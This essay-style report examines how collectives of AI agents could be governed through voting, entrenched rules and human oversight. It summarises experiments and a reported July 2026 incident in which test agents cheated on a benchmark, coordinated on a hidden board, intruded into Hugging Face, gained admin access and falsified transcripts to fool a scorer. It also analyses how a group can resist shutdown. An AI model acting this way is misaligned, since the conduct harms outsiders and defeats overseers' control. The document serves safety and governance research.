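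In the companion paper, *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, participants acquire voting rights by pledging tokens. An operator gains no votes by copying its agents and dividing its tokens among them, but a rich operator can buy influence. Software rejects any proposal that conflicts with the charter's core safety or ethical provisions. One body of agents would analyse each amendment's effects and another would test it against every existing provision, before a board of people ratifies it.

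Ruan's *Governance by Design* uses a scheme by the sociologist Talcott Parsons to list sixteen institutions that a society of agents should have. Lawmaking, the constitution and its amendment procedure, and the protection of basic values belong to three separate institutions, so an assembly that writes everyday rules can't redefine the values those rules serve. The scheme leaves open who votes, listing rule by a benevolent dictator, DAO voting and stakeholder forums as possible arrangements. Ruan applied it as a checklist to OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework with a large community, and found at most 19% of the checklist's 64 functions present. This may show where institutions are missing, but it doesn't test whether the proposed ones would work.

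MoltJournal, a scientific journal for research agents, is already running. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) describes its constitution as machine-readable and versioned, with a public log of activities and decisions. Keeping past versions would let a panel judge an agent by the rule in force when it filed its entry, and let researchers compare conduct before and after a rule change. Törnberg wants to compare matched groups of agents under different rules and revise the rules under human oversight. The paper lists this kind of learning as its seventh principle, but the journal implements only the first five.

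| Design | Who may propose | Who decides | What agents cannot change | What was tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCity | Any working agent with five sponsors | Agents, one vote each | Foundational and procedural rules | Small pilot only |
| *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* | Participants who pledge tokens | Token holders, then a human board | Core safety and ethical provisions | Nothing |
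| Parsonian architecture | Left open | Left open | Basic values, through ordinary lawmaking | A checklist applied to OpenClaw |
| MoltJournal | Not specified | Not specified, but people oversee revision | Human authority over goals and acceptable risks | No results reported |

### Experiments with agents that make rules

An early experiment, *Project Sid* (2024), gave the agents of a simulated society a constitution with a 20% tax. During the first ten minutes, the agents received five calls to put goods in community chests. Halfway through this period, they and three influencers, who argued consistently for or against the tax, gave feedback on the constitution. Everyone then received the amended text and five more tax calls. In a control condition, the constitution could not change. There were no police, so payment was voluntary. The design can show whether persuasion changes a law and whether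 the agents follow the new version. It is a weak test of whether agents make good laws, since it centred on one tax and had only four runs per configuration.

Other researchers have drawn on Nomic, a game by the philosopher Peter Suber in which changing the rules is a move. In *NomicLaw* (2025), agents spend five rounds on each of several dilemmas in AI law. In each round, every agent proposes a rule, defends it and votes for one proposal, which may be its own. A winning proposal earns 10 points and a tied one earns 5. If all the agents vote for themselves, they all tie, so an agent needs at least one other agent's vote to do better. The winning rules never take effect, so the game tests how well agents persuade each other, not whether their rules work.

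In *Internal vs. External*, Niranjani, Kumar and Phan (2026) put the agents' rules into effect. Groups of six agents running on GPT-OSS-120B started with an empty constitution and could amend it by majority vote every ten turns. Other groups had to follow a fixed constitution produced by an outside optimizer, using a method described in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026). In this method, a language model studies a simulated society, proposes changes to its rules and tests them. After 30 iterations, it keeps the version with the highest score. According to a summary of that paper, the resulting rules outperformed principles written by people by 123% and rules that a leading model wrote in one attempt by 67%.

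In one test, Niranjani and colleagues had the optimizer prepare rules for a public goods game in which each contributed token became 1.5 tokens for the group. The rules told agents to contribute all ten tokens and to punish those that didn't. The researchers then lowered the return but kept the rules. The table gives average stability scores, which combine productivity, survival and harm. The score cannot exceed about 0.60.

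| Group's return on each token | No constitution | Rules the agents voted on | Fixed rules from the optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
| 1.0 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

At a return of 0.75, six agents that contribute all their tokens get back 7.5 each, when they could have kept 10. The fixed rules still required them to contribute, and went from the best score to the worst. The agents' own rules scored better than no constitution at every return. The scores are hard to interpret, because the paper defines productivity in this game as use of the shared pool, which should fall when agents sensibly stop contributing. But the fixed rules had clearly become harmful, since each agent lost 2.5 tokens when all six contributed everything.

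In a grid world where agents gathered resources and built projects, the optimizer's rules also beat the agents' own. In a trading game, neither set of rules helped. The optimizer had a long search beforehand, while the agents had only a few votes during play, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of letting agents amend their rules. Niranjani and colleagues suggest starting with optimized rules and letting agents amend them, but they have not tested this.

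In 30 runs, the voting agents never proposed that members pay to punish each other. Niranjani and colleagues conclude that self-governing groups are reluctant to pass sanctions against their own members. However, agents could punish each other this way only in the ten public goods runs. The agents' rules also included a 5% penalty for low contributions, so the agents did not object to penalties as such. By Crawford and Ostrom's standard, this penalty was an empty threat because the rules included no way to enforce it.

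### Drafting a law and passing it

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) reports the most detailed experiment so far. Five agents share a fishery for up to 12 rounds and write laws as short computer programs. Software tests each proposal on a copy of the game and shows voters a summary of its effects. If a majority approves, the program runs every round from then on. Laws can limit catches, impose penalties, redistribute fish or remove a member.

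Each agent needs seven units of fish per round, or 35 for the group. After each harvest, the remaining fish double, up to the lake's capacity, so agents can safely take half of a full lake each round. Rehm tested eight models from four companies, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, with 40 runs per condition. A run succeeds if it reaches round 12 and nobody starves. Removing a member by law doesn't count as starvation.

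| Sustainable harvest per round by the end | Success without lawmaking (%) | Success with lawmaking (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50, more than enough | 52.5 | 75.0 |
| 32.5, after a period of plenty | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 28, too little for five | 0.0 | 2.5 |

Lawmaking seemed to help when fish were plentiful. In 12 matched pairs of runs, only the run with lawmaking succeeded, compared with three pairs in which only the run without it did. A gap at least this large would arise by chance about 3.5% of the time in a single test, but Rehm ran six such tests, and correcting for this raises the figure to 21%. The improvement is therefore promising but uncertain. Rehm found no significant improvement when fish were scarce.

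The agents drafted drastic laws but rarely passed them. They made 2,171 proposals in the main experiment and enacted 531. Limits on catches passed 35% of the time, while laws whose preview named a member to be removed passed 1.6% of the time. Rehm attributes the fishery's failure to the agents voting such laws down. But some of the rejected laws may have been bad because they would have removed more members than necessary. A harvest of 28 feeds four agents, so removing one could be enough if the lake is still full. In the poorest fishery, 91 of the 118 proposals that named members would have removed at least two.

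Three changes raised the success rate in that fishery. Letting the models reason at length raised it to 27.5%, and every successful run involved removing members. A starting reserve of 100 units also raised it to 27.5%, but all five agents stayed in ten of the eleven successful runs. Letting one agent enact laws alone raised it only to 15%, an increase that may be due to chance. A reserve of spare cluster time might likewise keep disputes in the library from turning into votes on whom to expel.

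Rehm also took one law from a game and asked agents to vote on different versions of it. When the preview named the agent that the law would remove immediately, 8.3% of votes were in favour, compared with 54.7% when the removal would happen only in a later crisis and the preview showed no effects. The delayed version still did much better when voters could read the whole program, and most voters mentioned the removal in their reasons, so hiding the removal doesn't explain the difference.

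In the library, a rule to expel any agent after three failed re-runs might therefore pass easily while no agent has failed three. Making such a rule before anyone knows whom it will expel can be fairer, but voters may give too little weight to its harm. Testing the rule on past cases could show voters how many agents it would have expelled without naming any. In a follow-up by Rehm, support was 15% when the preview showed only that one agent would be removed immediately, so a number alone may make voters cautious. All these votes were on versions of a single law, so results may differ for other laws.

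### How an operator can capture the vote

The wording of a prompt can also change how agents vote. In another test by Rehm, when there weren't enough fish for everyone, agents approved their own removal in 91% of votes after reading a sentence about duty to the community, but in 2.5% after reading a sentence about self-interest. An operator writes its agents' prompts, so it can probably get them to vote the same way.

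Suppose the library's largest operator, company A, runs 40 of the 100 agents. If amendments need two-thirds of all members, it needs 27 more votes. It could persuade other operators, or it could register $x$ new copies of its own agents. It then controls the vote if

$$40 + x \ge \tfrac{2}{3}(100 + x), \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad x \ge 80$$

With 80 more copies, company A has 120 of 180 votes, the two-thirds it needs to pass an amendment. Requiring a deposit for each agent makes this expensive, but company A may still do it if the amendment earns it more than the deposits cost. The two-thirds rule also gives company A a veto from the start, because the other 60 agents can't reach the required 67 votes without it.

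Suppose the other seven operators run 20, 10, 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 agents. The table compares four ways to count the votes.

| Voting rule | Votes company A needs from others | Can company A block a change alone? | Effect of 80 new copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per agent, two-thirds to pass | 27 agents | Yes | Company A can pass anything |
| One per verified operator, two-thirds to pass | 5 operators | No | None |
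| Two-thirds of agents and two-thirds of operators | 27 agents and 5 operators | Yes | It still needs 5 operators |
| One per agent, up to 20 per operator, two-thirds to pass | 34 votes | No | None |

Giving each operator one vote stops operators from gaining votes by copying their agents, but the six smallest operators, with 40 agents in total, could then change the rules against the wishes of the two that run the other 60. Company A could also gain votes by setting up new companies. It would need 13 of them to control 14 of 21 votes, so the rule depends on how well the library checks who owns each operator. Capping each operator's votes is a reasonable compromise, though it needs the same checks.

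AgentCity links every agent to a responsible person or organisation but gives each agent a vote. To find agents that vote as a bloc, it looks for pairs with unusually similar rankings of proposals. Ruan and Zhang plan to test this with five agents that submit identical rankings, which they acknowledge is the easiest case to detect. The method could also raise false alarms. Five proposals can be ranked in 120 ways, so if 100 agents ranked them at random, about 41 pairs would match exactly. Honest agents running on the same model would probably match more often.

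A majority can also abuse its power without fake identities. Suppose 67 of the 100 agents vote to divide all the cluster time among themselves. If everyone had equal shares before, each of the 67 gets 49% more time and the other 33 get none. Counting operators makes such a majority harder to form but doesn't prevent it. To do that, the library would need a rule that ordinary amendments cannot change.

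### Rules that are harder to change

An entrenched clause is a rule that members can change only by a harder procedure than usual, or not at all. The library might entrench the public log, the definition of an operator, and each member's right to a hearing and a fair share of cluster time. Similarly, players of Nomic can amend some of its starting rules only after a unanimous vote to make them amendable.

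The clause on amendments needs the same protection. According to *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025), Suber saw a paradox in using a rule to authorize its own amendment. In the library, self-amendment creates a loophole. If 67 agents vote once to lower the threshold to a simple majority, 51 agents can make every later change, including changes that most of the original 67 would have opposed. Changing the threshold should therefore be harder than making other changes under it. But entrenchment also protects bad rules. Entrenching the duty to contribute in Niranjani and colleagues' game would have been disastrous once the return fell to 0.75.

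A delay before a rule takes effect gives operators time to spot a mistake, appeal or withdraw their agents, but it also leaves known exploits open. If agents file 100 false entries a day through a gap in the rules, a week's delay allows 700 more. The library could let a small panel immediately impose an emergency rule that expires after three days unless the members confirm it.

Expiry dates are useful for new penalties and emergency powers because supporters have to show that these measures still work to get them renewed. But expiry dates are risky for safeguards. If the duty to re-run entries expired every six months unless members voted to renew it, agents that file false entries could end it just by keeping enough members from voting.

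Small amendments can also add up to a change that the members would have rejected as a whole. Suppose the library re-runs 10% of entries, and members vote four times to cut the rate by two percentage points to save cluster time. At 10%, the chance of checking at least one of a cheat's false entries passes 50% once the cheat has filed seven. At 2%, it passes 50% only after 35.

*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* relies on its charter to prevent this kind of drift. But checking changes against the charter only catches problems that the charter covers. If it doesn't set a minimum rate for re-runs, four two-point cuts pass as easily as one. The library could entrench a minimum of 5%, or show voters the total change over the past year alongside each new proposal.

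Frequent amendments also make it harder for agents to plan. An agent may spend a week on simulations because the current rules reward them, then find that a vote has cut the reward before it can file the results. Fixed rules avoid this problem. In the original public goods game, scores varied about an eighth as much between runs under the optimizer's constitution as under the agents' own rules. However, stable rules stop being an advantage when they no longer fit the circumstances.

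The library can let some rules change faster than others. Members might adjust the re-run rate every week within fixed limits, since a change affects few long-term plans. They might change rewards only once a quarter, with the old rate still applying to simulations already under way. Changes to voting rights could require two votes six months apart, so a company would have to keep its 80 extra copies registered, with their deposits locked up, for half a year.

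## Keeping the collective answerable to people

Every institution described so far would help a collective pursue whatever aim it has, including one that its operators would forbid. Suppose most of the library's agents settled on filing invented results. Monitors could check that the invented results were consistent, panels could resolve disputes over which agent invents values for which compound, and graduated sanctions could pressure honest members into doing the same.

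Törnberg therefore separates collective capability, which is what a population of agents can accomplish, from collective alignment, which is whether its activities stay within the aims and limits that people have set. Designers can easily focus on capability and forget alignment. *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow* (Fei, Guo and Xiao, 2026) treats historical political institutions as models for organising agents, because societies have long had to decide who proposes, who reviews, who executes and how to correct errors. Groups with harmful aims must also decide these things, so deciding them does not by itself ensure alignment.

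A small calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose the collective pursues a forbidden aim with probability $q$, doing harm $H$ per day, and otherwise does work worth $B$ per day. If an institution multiplies its capability by $k$, the expected value per day is

$$k\,[(1-q)B - qH]$$

The expected value is positive only if $q$ is below $B/(B+H)$. With $B = 10$ and $H = 190$, the limit is 5%. If $q$ is 4%, tripling the collective's capability raises the expected value from 2 to 6. If $q$ is 6%, the same change lowers it from −2 to −6. But an institution may also change $q$, and an incident in July 2026 gives some evidence of how.

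### What the agents at OpenAI organised

OpenAI was testing its models by running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, some of which turned out to be impossible. It meant each agent to work alone, but some that were stuck discovered they could leave messages for one another in a shared internal system, and on 8 July one asked for help there. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. According to its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of them joined an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

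Most of the agents had already obtained their answers by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked, because they believed it would also check how they had found the answers. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

Nobody gave these agents an institution, but they built many of the parts of one within five days.

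| Part of an institution | What the agents did |
|---|---|
| Identity | They used lasting names, and after a case of mistaken identity at least 19 of them published keys for signing messages |
| Roles | One coordinator sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and others recruited volunteers |
| Rights over shared work | A file could have an "owner", and other agents could call HOLD or VETO |
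| Precedent | When an owner went silent, a teammate looked up how long an earlier agent had waited, announced a countdown and took over |
| Contributions to the group | Volunteers ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks |

METR noticed no free-riding on others' work. This may be because about 95% of the agents ran on the same model, or because OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate in some settings. But recruiters pressured reluctant volunteers, telling one to honour its commitment because its sacrifice would save hundreds of others.

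The organisation often worked badly. One agent announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it. In a message reproduced in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent complains that others had ignored requests to pause. METR relied on AI agents to read most of the material, and warns that their summaries may exaggerate how well the collective coordinated.

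### Who objected

METR found one agent that refused to take part in the attack because it considered the activity malicious. Another kept using stolen access but held back from deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines. A third asked the message board for permission to email a real researcher and request access to a dataset. A peer vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating people to get around security), and the agent that had asked seems to have obeyed.

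Such restraint was rare. Of the 533 agents that had used the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly joined in. In about 1,300 transcripts, METR found only three to six cases where an agent considered alerting people, and none where one did. Some of these agents thought reporting was not their task, and others saw no way to reach anyone. Some agents instead raised their concerns on the message board, as if it were the proper authority. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that agents sometimes asked one another what was allowed.

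OpenAI describes an agent that paused after recognising that it should not harm real infrastructure. Another agent then wrote "GO" on the board and set a six-minute deadline. OpenAI gives this as an example of how agents that trust each other's goals can do things nobody intended.

It is less clear how much the agents' organisation contributed to the attack. METR had an AI system classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The system labelled 97 as interested in the scorer, but only 25 as acting on an assignment from another agent and 21 as wanting to help peers. METR did not have time to check these labels carefully. Most agents may therefore have had their own reasons to attack, with the board providing the means.

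Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation also points out in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The near-absence of dissent on the board therefore doesn't show that a typical group of agents would have gone along with the attack.

### Would a formal institution have helped?

An institution could address the reasons agents gave for not alerting anyone. It could make reporting part of every agent's task, provide a channel that reaches a person, and state that other agents cannot authorise a breach. Few agents would have to use the channel. If six agents each have an independent 50% chance of reporting, the chance of at least one report is 98%. With three agents, it is 88%.

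A right to declare a task broken might have helped even earlier. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board came from a set of 198 that none of its models had solved. If the agents could have handed these tasks back without penalty, they would have had less reason to look for help. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, quotes OpenAI's plan to reward models that identify broken tasks, ask for clarification or stop safely.

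Open channels would also let people read the agents' messages while they can still intervene, but this helps only if someone understands the messages. An OpenAI team had observed agents using a message board in late May, yet the people who handled a related outage in early July did not know how significant the board was. Their repairs happened to erase it, and the agents had a new one by 8 July.

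But formal enforcement powers could have made the attack harder to stop. Over 90% of the established agents on the board joined it, so a vote requiring a two-thirds majority would probably have approved it. The agent that refused could then have faced a sanction for defying the decision. The agents that learned to enforce a taboo on harmless berries show that agents' readiness to punish doesn't depend on whether the rule is good. Anderson also describes an experiment at Anthropic in which agents with conflicting goals for the same codebase tried to shut each other down.

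An institution could protect agents from people as well. Anderson cites work by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond showing that a group can resist correction even if each member accepts correction and shutdown (is "corrigible"). Suppose that company A stops agent 47, and another member then takes over its unfinished simulations under the library's rules. Every agent obeys its own operator, but the work continues until all eight operators act together. Something similar happened at OpenAI, where an agent with little of its budget left passed its notes to a successor with much more left.

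The incident supports giving agents a protected way to complain to people more than giving them their own courts and penalties. If the library allows its agents to punish each other, no rule or vote should let them penalize a member for contacting an operator, and the agents should have no control over the reporting channel.

### Seven principles

Törnberg draws seven principles for AI institutions from political economy, organisation theory and research on how groups acquire knowledge. The table applies them to the library. Most of the possible problems it lists come from Törnberg's discussion.

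| Principle | In the library | Possible problem |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal contributions | Agents earn the right to file entries by reviewing others | Hasty reviews that only earn credit |
| Accountable and contestable authority | Agents stay on panels only while their rulings hold up, and losers can appeal | Panel members conform to protect their record |
| Separate functions | One group checks whether a result is sound, another decides how much attention it deserves | Weaker coordination |
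| Independent perspectives | Reviewers come from different operators and model families, and judge before seeing other reviews | Discoveries spread more slowly |
| Organised criticism and correction | Agents earn credit for repeating old simulations and finding errors | Baseless or strategic challenges |
| Human direction and delegated autonomy | People choose the research goals and acceptable risks, and agents choose the methods | Agents pursue only what the goal measures |
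| Learning and adaptation | Operators compare groups under different rules, then revise the rules | Rules that work alone fail in combination |

OpenAI's agents followed several of these principles without anyone asking them to. They contributed to shared projects, divided the work, corrected each other's mistaken theories and revised their conventions. Only the sixth principle directly requires people to set the aim, and it is the one the agents most clearly violated. A collective could score well on the other six and still attack a company. MoltJournal implements the first five, so it tests collective capability better than it tests human control.

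Törnberg does not claim that the principles are proven, and calls for experiments that measure capability and alignment separately. Such experiments can show whether agents keep to the aims people gave them, but not whether those aims were legitimate.

### Ways of keeping human authority

The operators of the library could keep control in five ways, each of which affects how fast the agents can work.

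| Means | What it secures | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed outer limits | Some acts stay off limits, however the agents vote | Little for ordinary work, but a justified exception has to wait for people |
| Human veto | A person considers an act before it happens | Minutes to days for each decision |
| External audit | Outsiders find out what the agents did | None at the time, but the findings come later |
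| Operator liability | Somebody has to pay, and so has a reason to prevent a repeat | None directly, though operators may add checks |
| Shutdown outside the agents' jurisdiction | People can stop what everything else missed | None until people use it, but then honest work stops too |

Isolation was meant to be an outer limit for OpenAI's agents, but it failed. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that every security objective needs several overlapping and independent controls. If three controls each fail against one attempt in ten, and their failures are independent, all three fail against one attempt in 1,000. But if 1,200 agents each make one independent attempt, there is about a 70% chance that at least one gets through, and that agent can tell the rest how. Outer limits therefore work best when there is also a limit on how freely agents can share what they find.

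OpenAI had also run these tests with reduced safeguards. It later found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with the instructions and software used in the public version of ChatGPT. This is OpenAI's own measurement, but it suggests that the July result is a poor guide to how often agents with full safeguards would do the same.

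A human veto is only practical for rare decisions. Between 7 and 13 July, the agents posted 3,810 messages that METR classified as coordination. One person spending two minutes on each would need 127 hours to review them. The library could reserve the veto for acts such as connecting to an outside system or deleting records. For these acts, silence should count as refusal, because otherwise an agent can allow 40 seconds for objections and go ahead. The controlling software should also check that each approval carries a person's digital signature, so that "GO" from another agent has no effect.

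External audits don't slow the agents, but they depend on what the company lets the auditors see. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the period and could remove non-public information from the report. METR took no payment and states that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report says otherwise. But the agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigation. In a comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, a copy of the report on LessWrong, a reader calls for access like that of the NTSB, which investigates transport accidents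 in the US.

The auditors also had to use GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack, to read the transcripts, and METR could not rule out that it presented a misleading picture. About 7% of the transcripts also contained small passages that agents had falsified while testing ways to fool the scorer. An audit of the library should therefore use models from a different family than the agents it investigates, and keep its logs where no agent can edit them. Semafor's *OpenAI hack shows emergent AI risks* (2026) quotes a warning that the difficulty of overseeing agents is growing faster than AI's ability to help people do it.

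Liability gives operators a reason to pay for the other measures, but it applies only after harm is done, and money can't repair some harm. It may also do little to deter an operator with little money, so the library could require insurance before it admits an operator's agents.

Shutdown is useful as a last resort only if the agents cannot vote on it, delay it or control the machines it runs on. On 19 July, the day an alert prompted OpenAI to investigate, agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. A shutdown switch that depended on that cluster might not have worked. OpenAI began stopping the tests shortly after investigating the alert. By 23 July, its staff reported shutting down all work with the family of research models involved, but on 29 July they had to shut down one more version they had found. The 11-day delay between the first message on the new board and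 the alert caused more harm than the time the shutdown took, so faster detection would probably have helped more than a faster shutdown.

### Whose people decide

All of OpenAI's agents had one owner, so it was at least clear who could stop them. The library has eight operators, and if one wants to shut everything down and the other seven disagree, giving humans the final say doesn't settle which of them decides. The operators could agree that any one of them can pause shared activity for a day, but that a longer shutdown needs a majority. This would let a company interrupt its rivals' work, so the library might charge for pauses that turn out to be unjustified.

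In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) applies Thomas Hobbes's distinction between an actor, who speaks or acts for someone, and the author, who authorised the act and is bound by it. If a person authorises an agent to negotiate, the person is the author of each bargain the agent makes. But when thousands of agents bargain with each other, they arrive at going prices and standard terms that nobody authorised. In the same way, each company in the library can approve everything its own agent does without having approved the habits the agents develop together. For example, two firms' agents can divide a market without an agreement.

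Baronchelli and his colleagues ran experiments with a naming game, which rewards agents for choosing the same name as their partner. The population could develop a strong preference for one name even when no individual agent showed it. An operator that inspected only its own agents would have missed this preference.

People may not notice that these terms disadvantage them. Baronchelli describes Project Deal, a market in which Anthropic's models traded goods for 69 of its employees. In two simulated runs, the same broken folding bike sold for $38 when a weaker model represented the seller and $65 when a stronger one did. Yet employees with the weaker model rated their deals about as fair as the others did. A university with weak agents might receive less cluster time than it could have had and never complain. An auditor could detect this by having different models argue for the same request.

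Hobbes's remedy for disorder was a single sovereign. Baronchelli thinks it more likely that a few platforms will each govern their own agents tightly, with nobody to settle disputes between platforms. He prefers to divide powers among different institutions, as in markets. In the library, the operators might write the limits, an independent panel might hear complaints, and an outside auditor might hold the logs. A company that captured one of these bodies would not control the others. But divided powers can slow an urgent decision or let each body pass responsibility to another, so the rules have to specify who acts first in an emergency.

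Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça (2026), in *Governing AI Agents with Democratic ‘Algorithmic Institutions’*, want more people involved in governing AI agents. They regard algorithms as institutions because algorithms set rules for interaction and influence who gets what. On this view, AI agents are both institutions and actors, since they help make the rules they act under. The usual proposal is to govern agents with more algorithms for identity, registration and monitoring. Almeida and colleagues object that each added layer leaves less room for human judgement. A governance graph run by software would have the same problem unless people could inspect it, contest its decisions and change it.

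They propose that people define and record each agent's objectives, so that responsibility for its actions can be traced to someone. They also want people to lead audits and developers to follow democratic principles when designing agents. They favour polycentric governance, in which many centres of authority act independently and those affected take part directly. Small trials under human supervision could show what works locally. Their example is GovAI, an Australian platform where public servants develop and test uses of AI.

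This gives outsiders a better chance of being heard than a council of operators would, but speed is a problem, as Almeida and colleagues emphasise. METR's staff could not have read 1,300 very long transcripts in six days, and they judged the investigation infeasible without AI. In practice, a human-led audit may mean that people choose the questions, check samples and answer for the conclusions. Many independent centres would also need a way to settle conflicts among themselves, a gap that worries Baronchelli.

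### Redress for outsiders

Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's tests. It cut off the intruders on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's own data. The two companies did not compare findings until 20 July, when they discovered that they were investigating the same stolen credentials. Hugging Face was a technology company that kept good logs, and the agents had a single operator that came forward. A small business harmed by agents from several operators would have a harder time finding out who was responsible.

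Suppose a battery maker that isn't a member of the library loses $100,000 on a prototype because it relied on a false entry that the agents had marked as checked. Only members can use the library's disputes procedure, and each of the eight operators can blame the others. The library could let outsiders file complaints with a person, preserve the logs once a complaint arrives, and pay proven claims from a common fund. The battery maker could then claim its loss without having to work out which agent invented the result and which ones failed to notice.

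The operators would still have to divide the bill. If each pays an eighth, company A saves only $12,500 by preventing the whole loss, so it won't pay $20,000 for checks that would prevent it. Charging operators according to their agents' part in the breach gives them a better reason to prevent it, but those shares take longer to work out. The fund could pay the battery maker first and leave the operators to argue about their shares afterwards.
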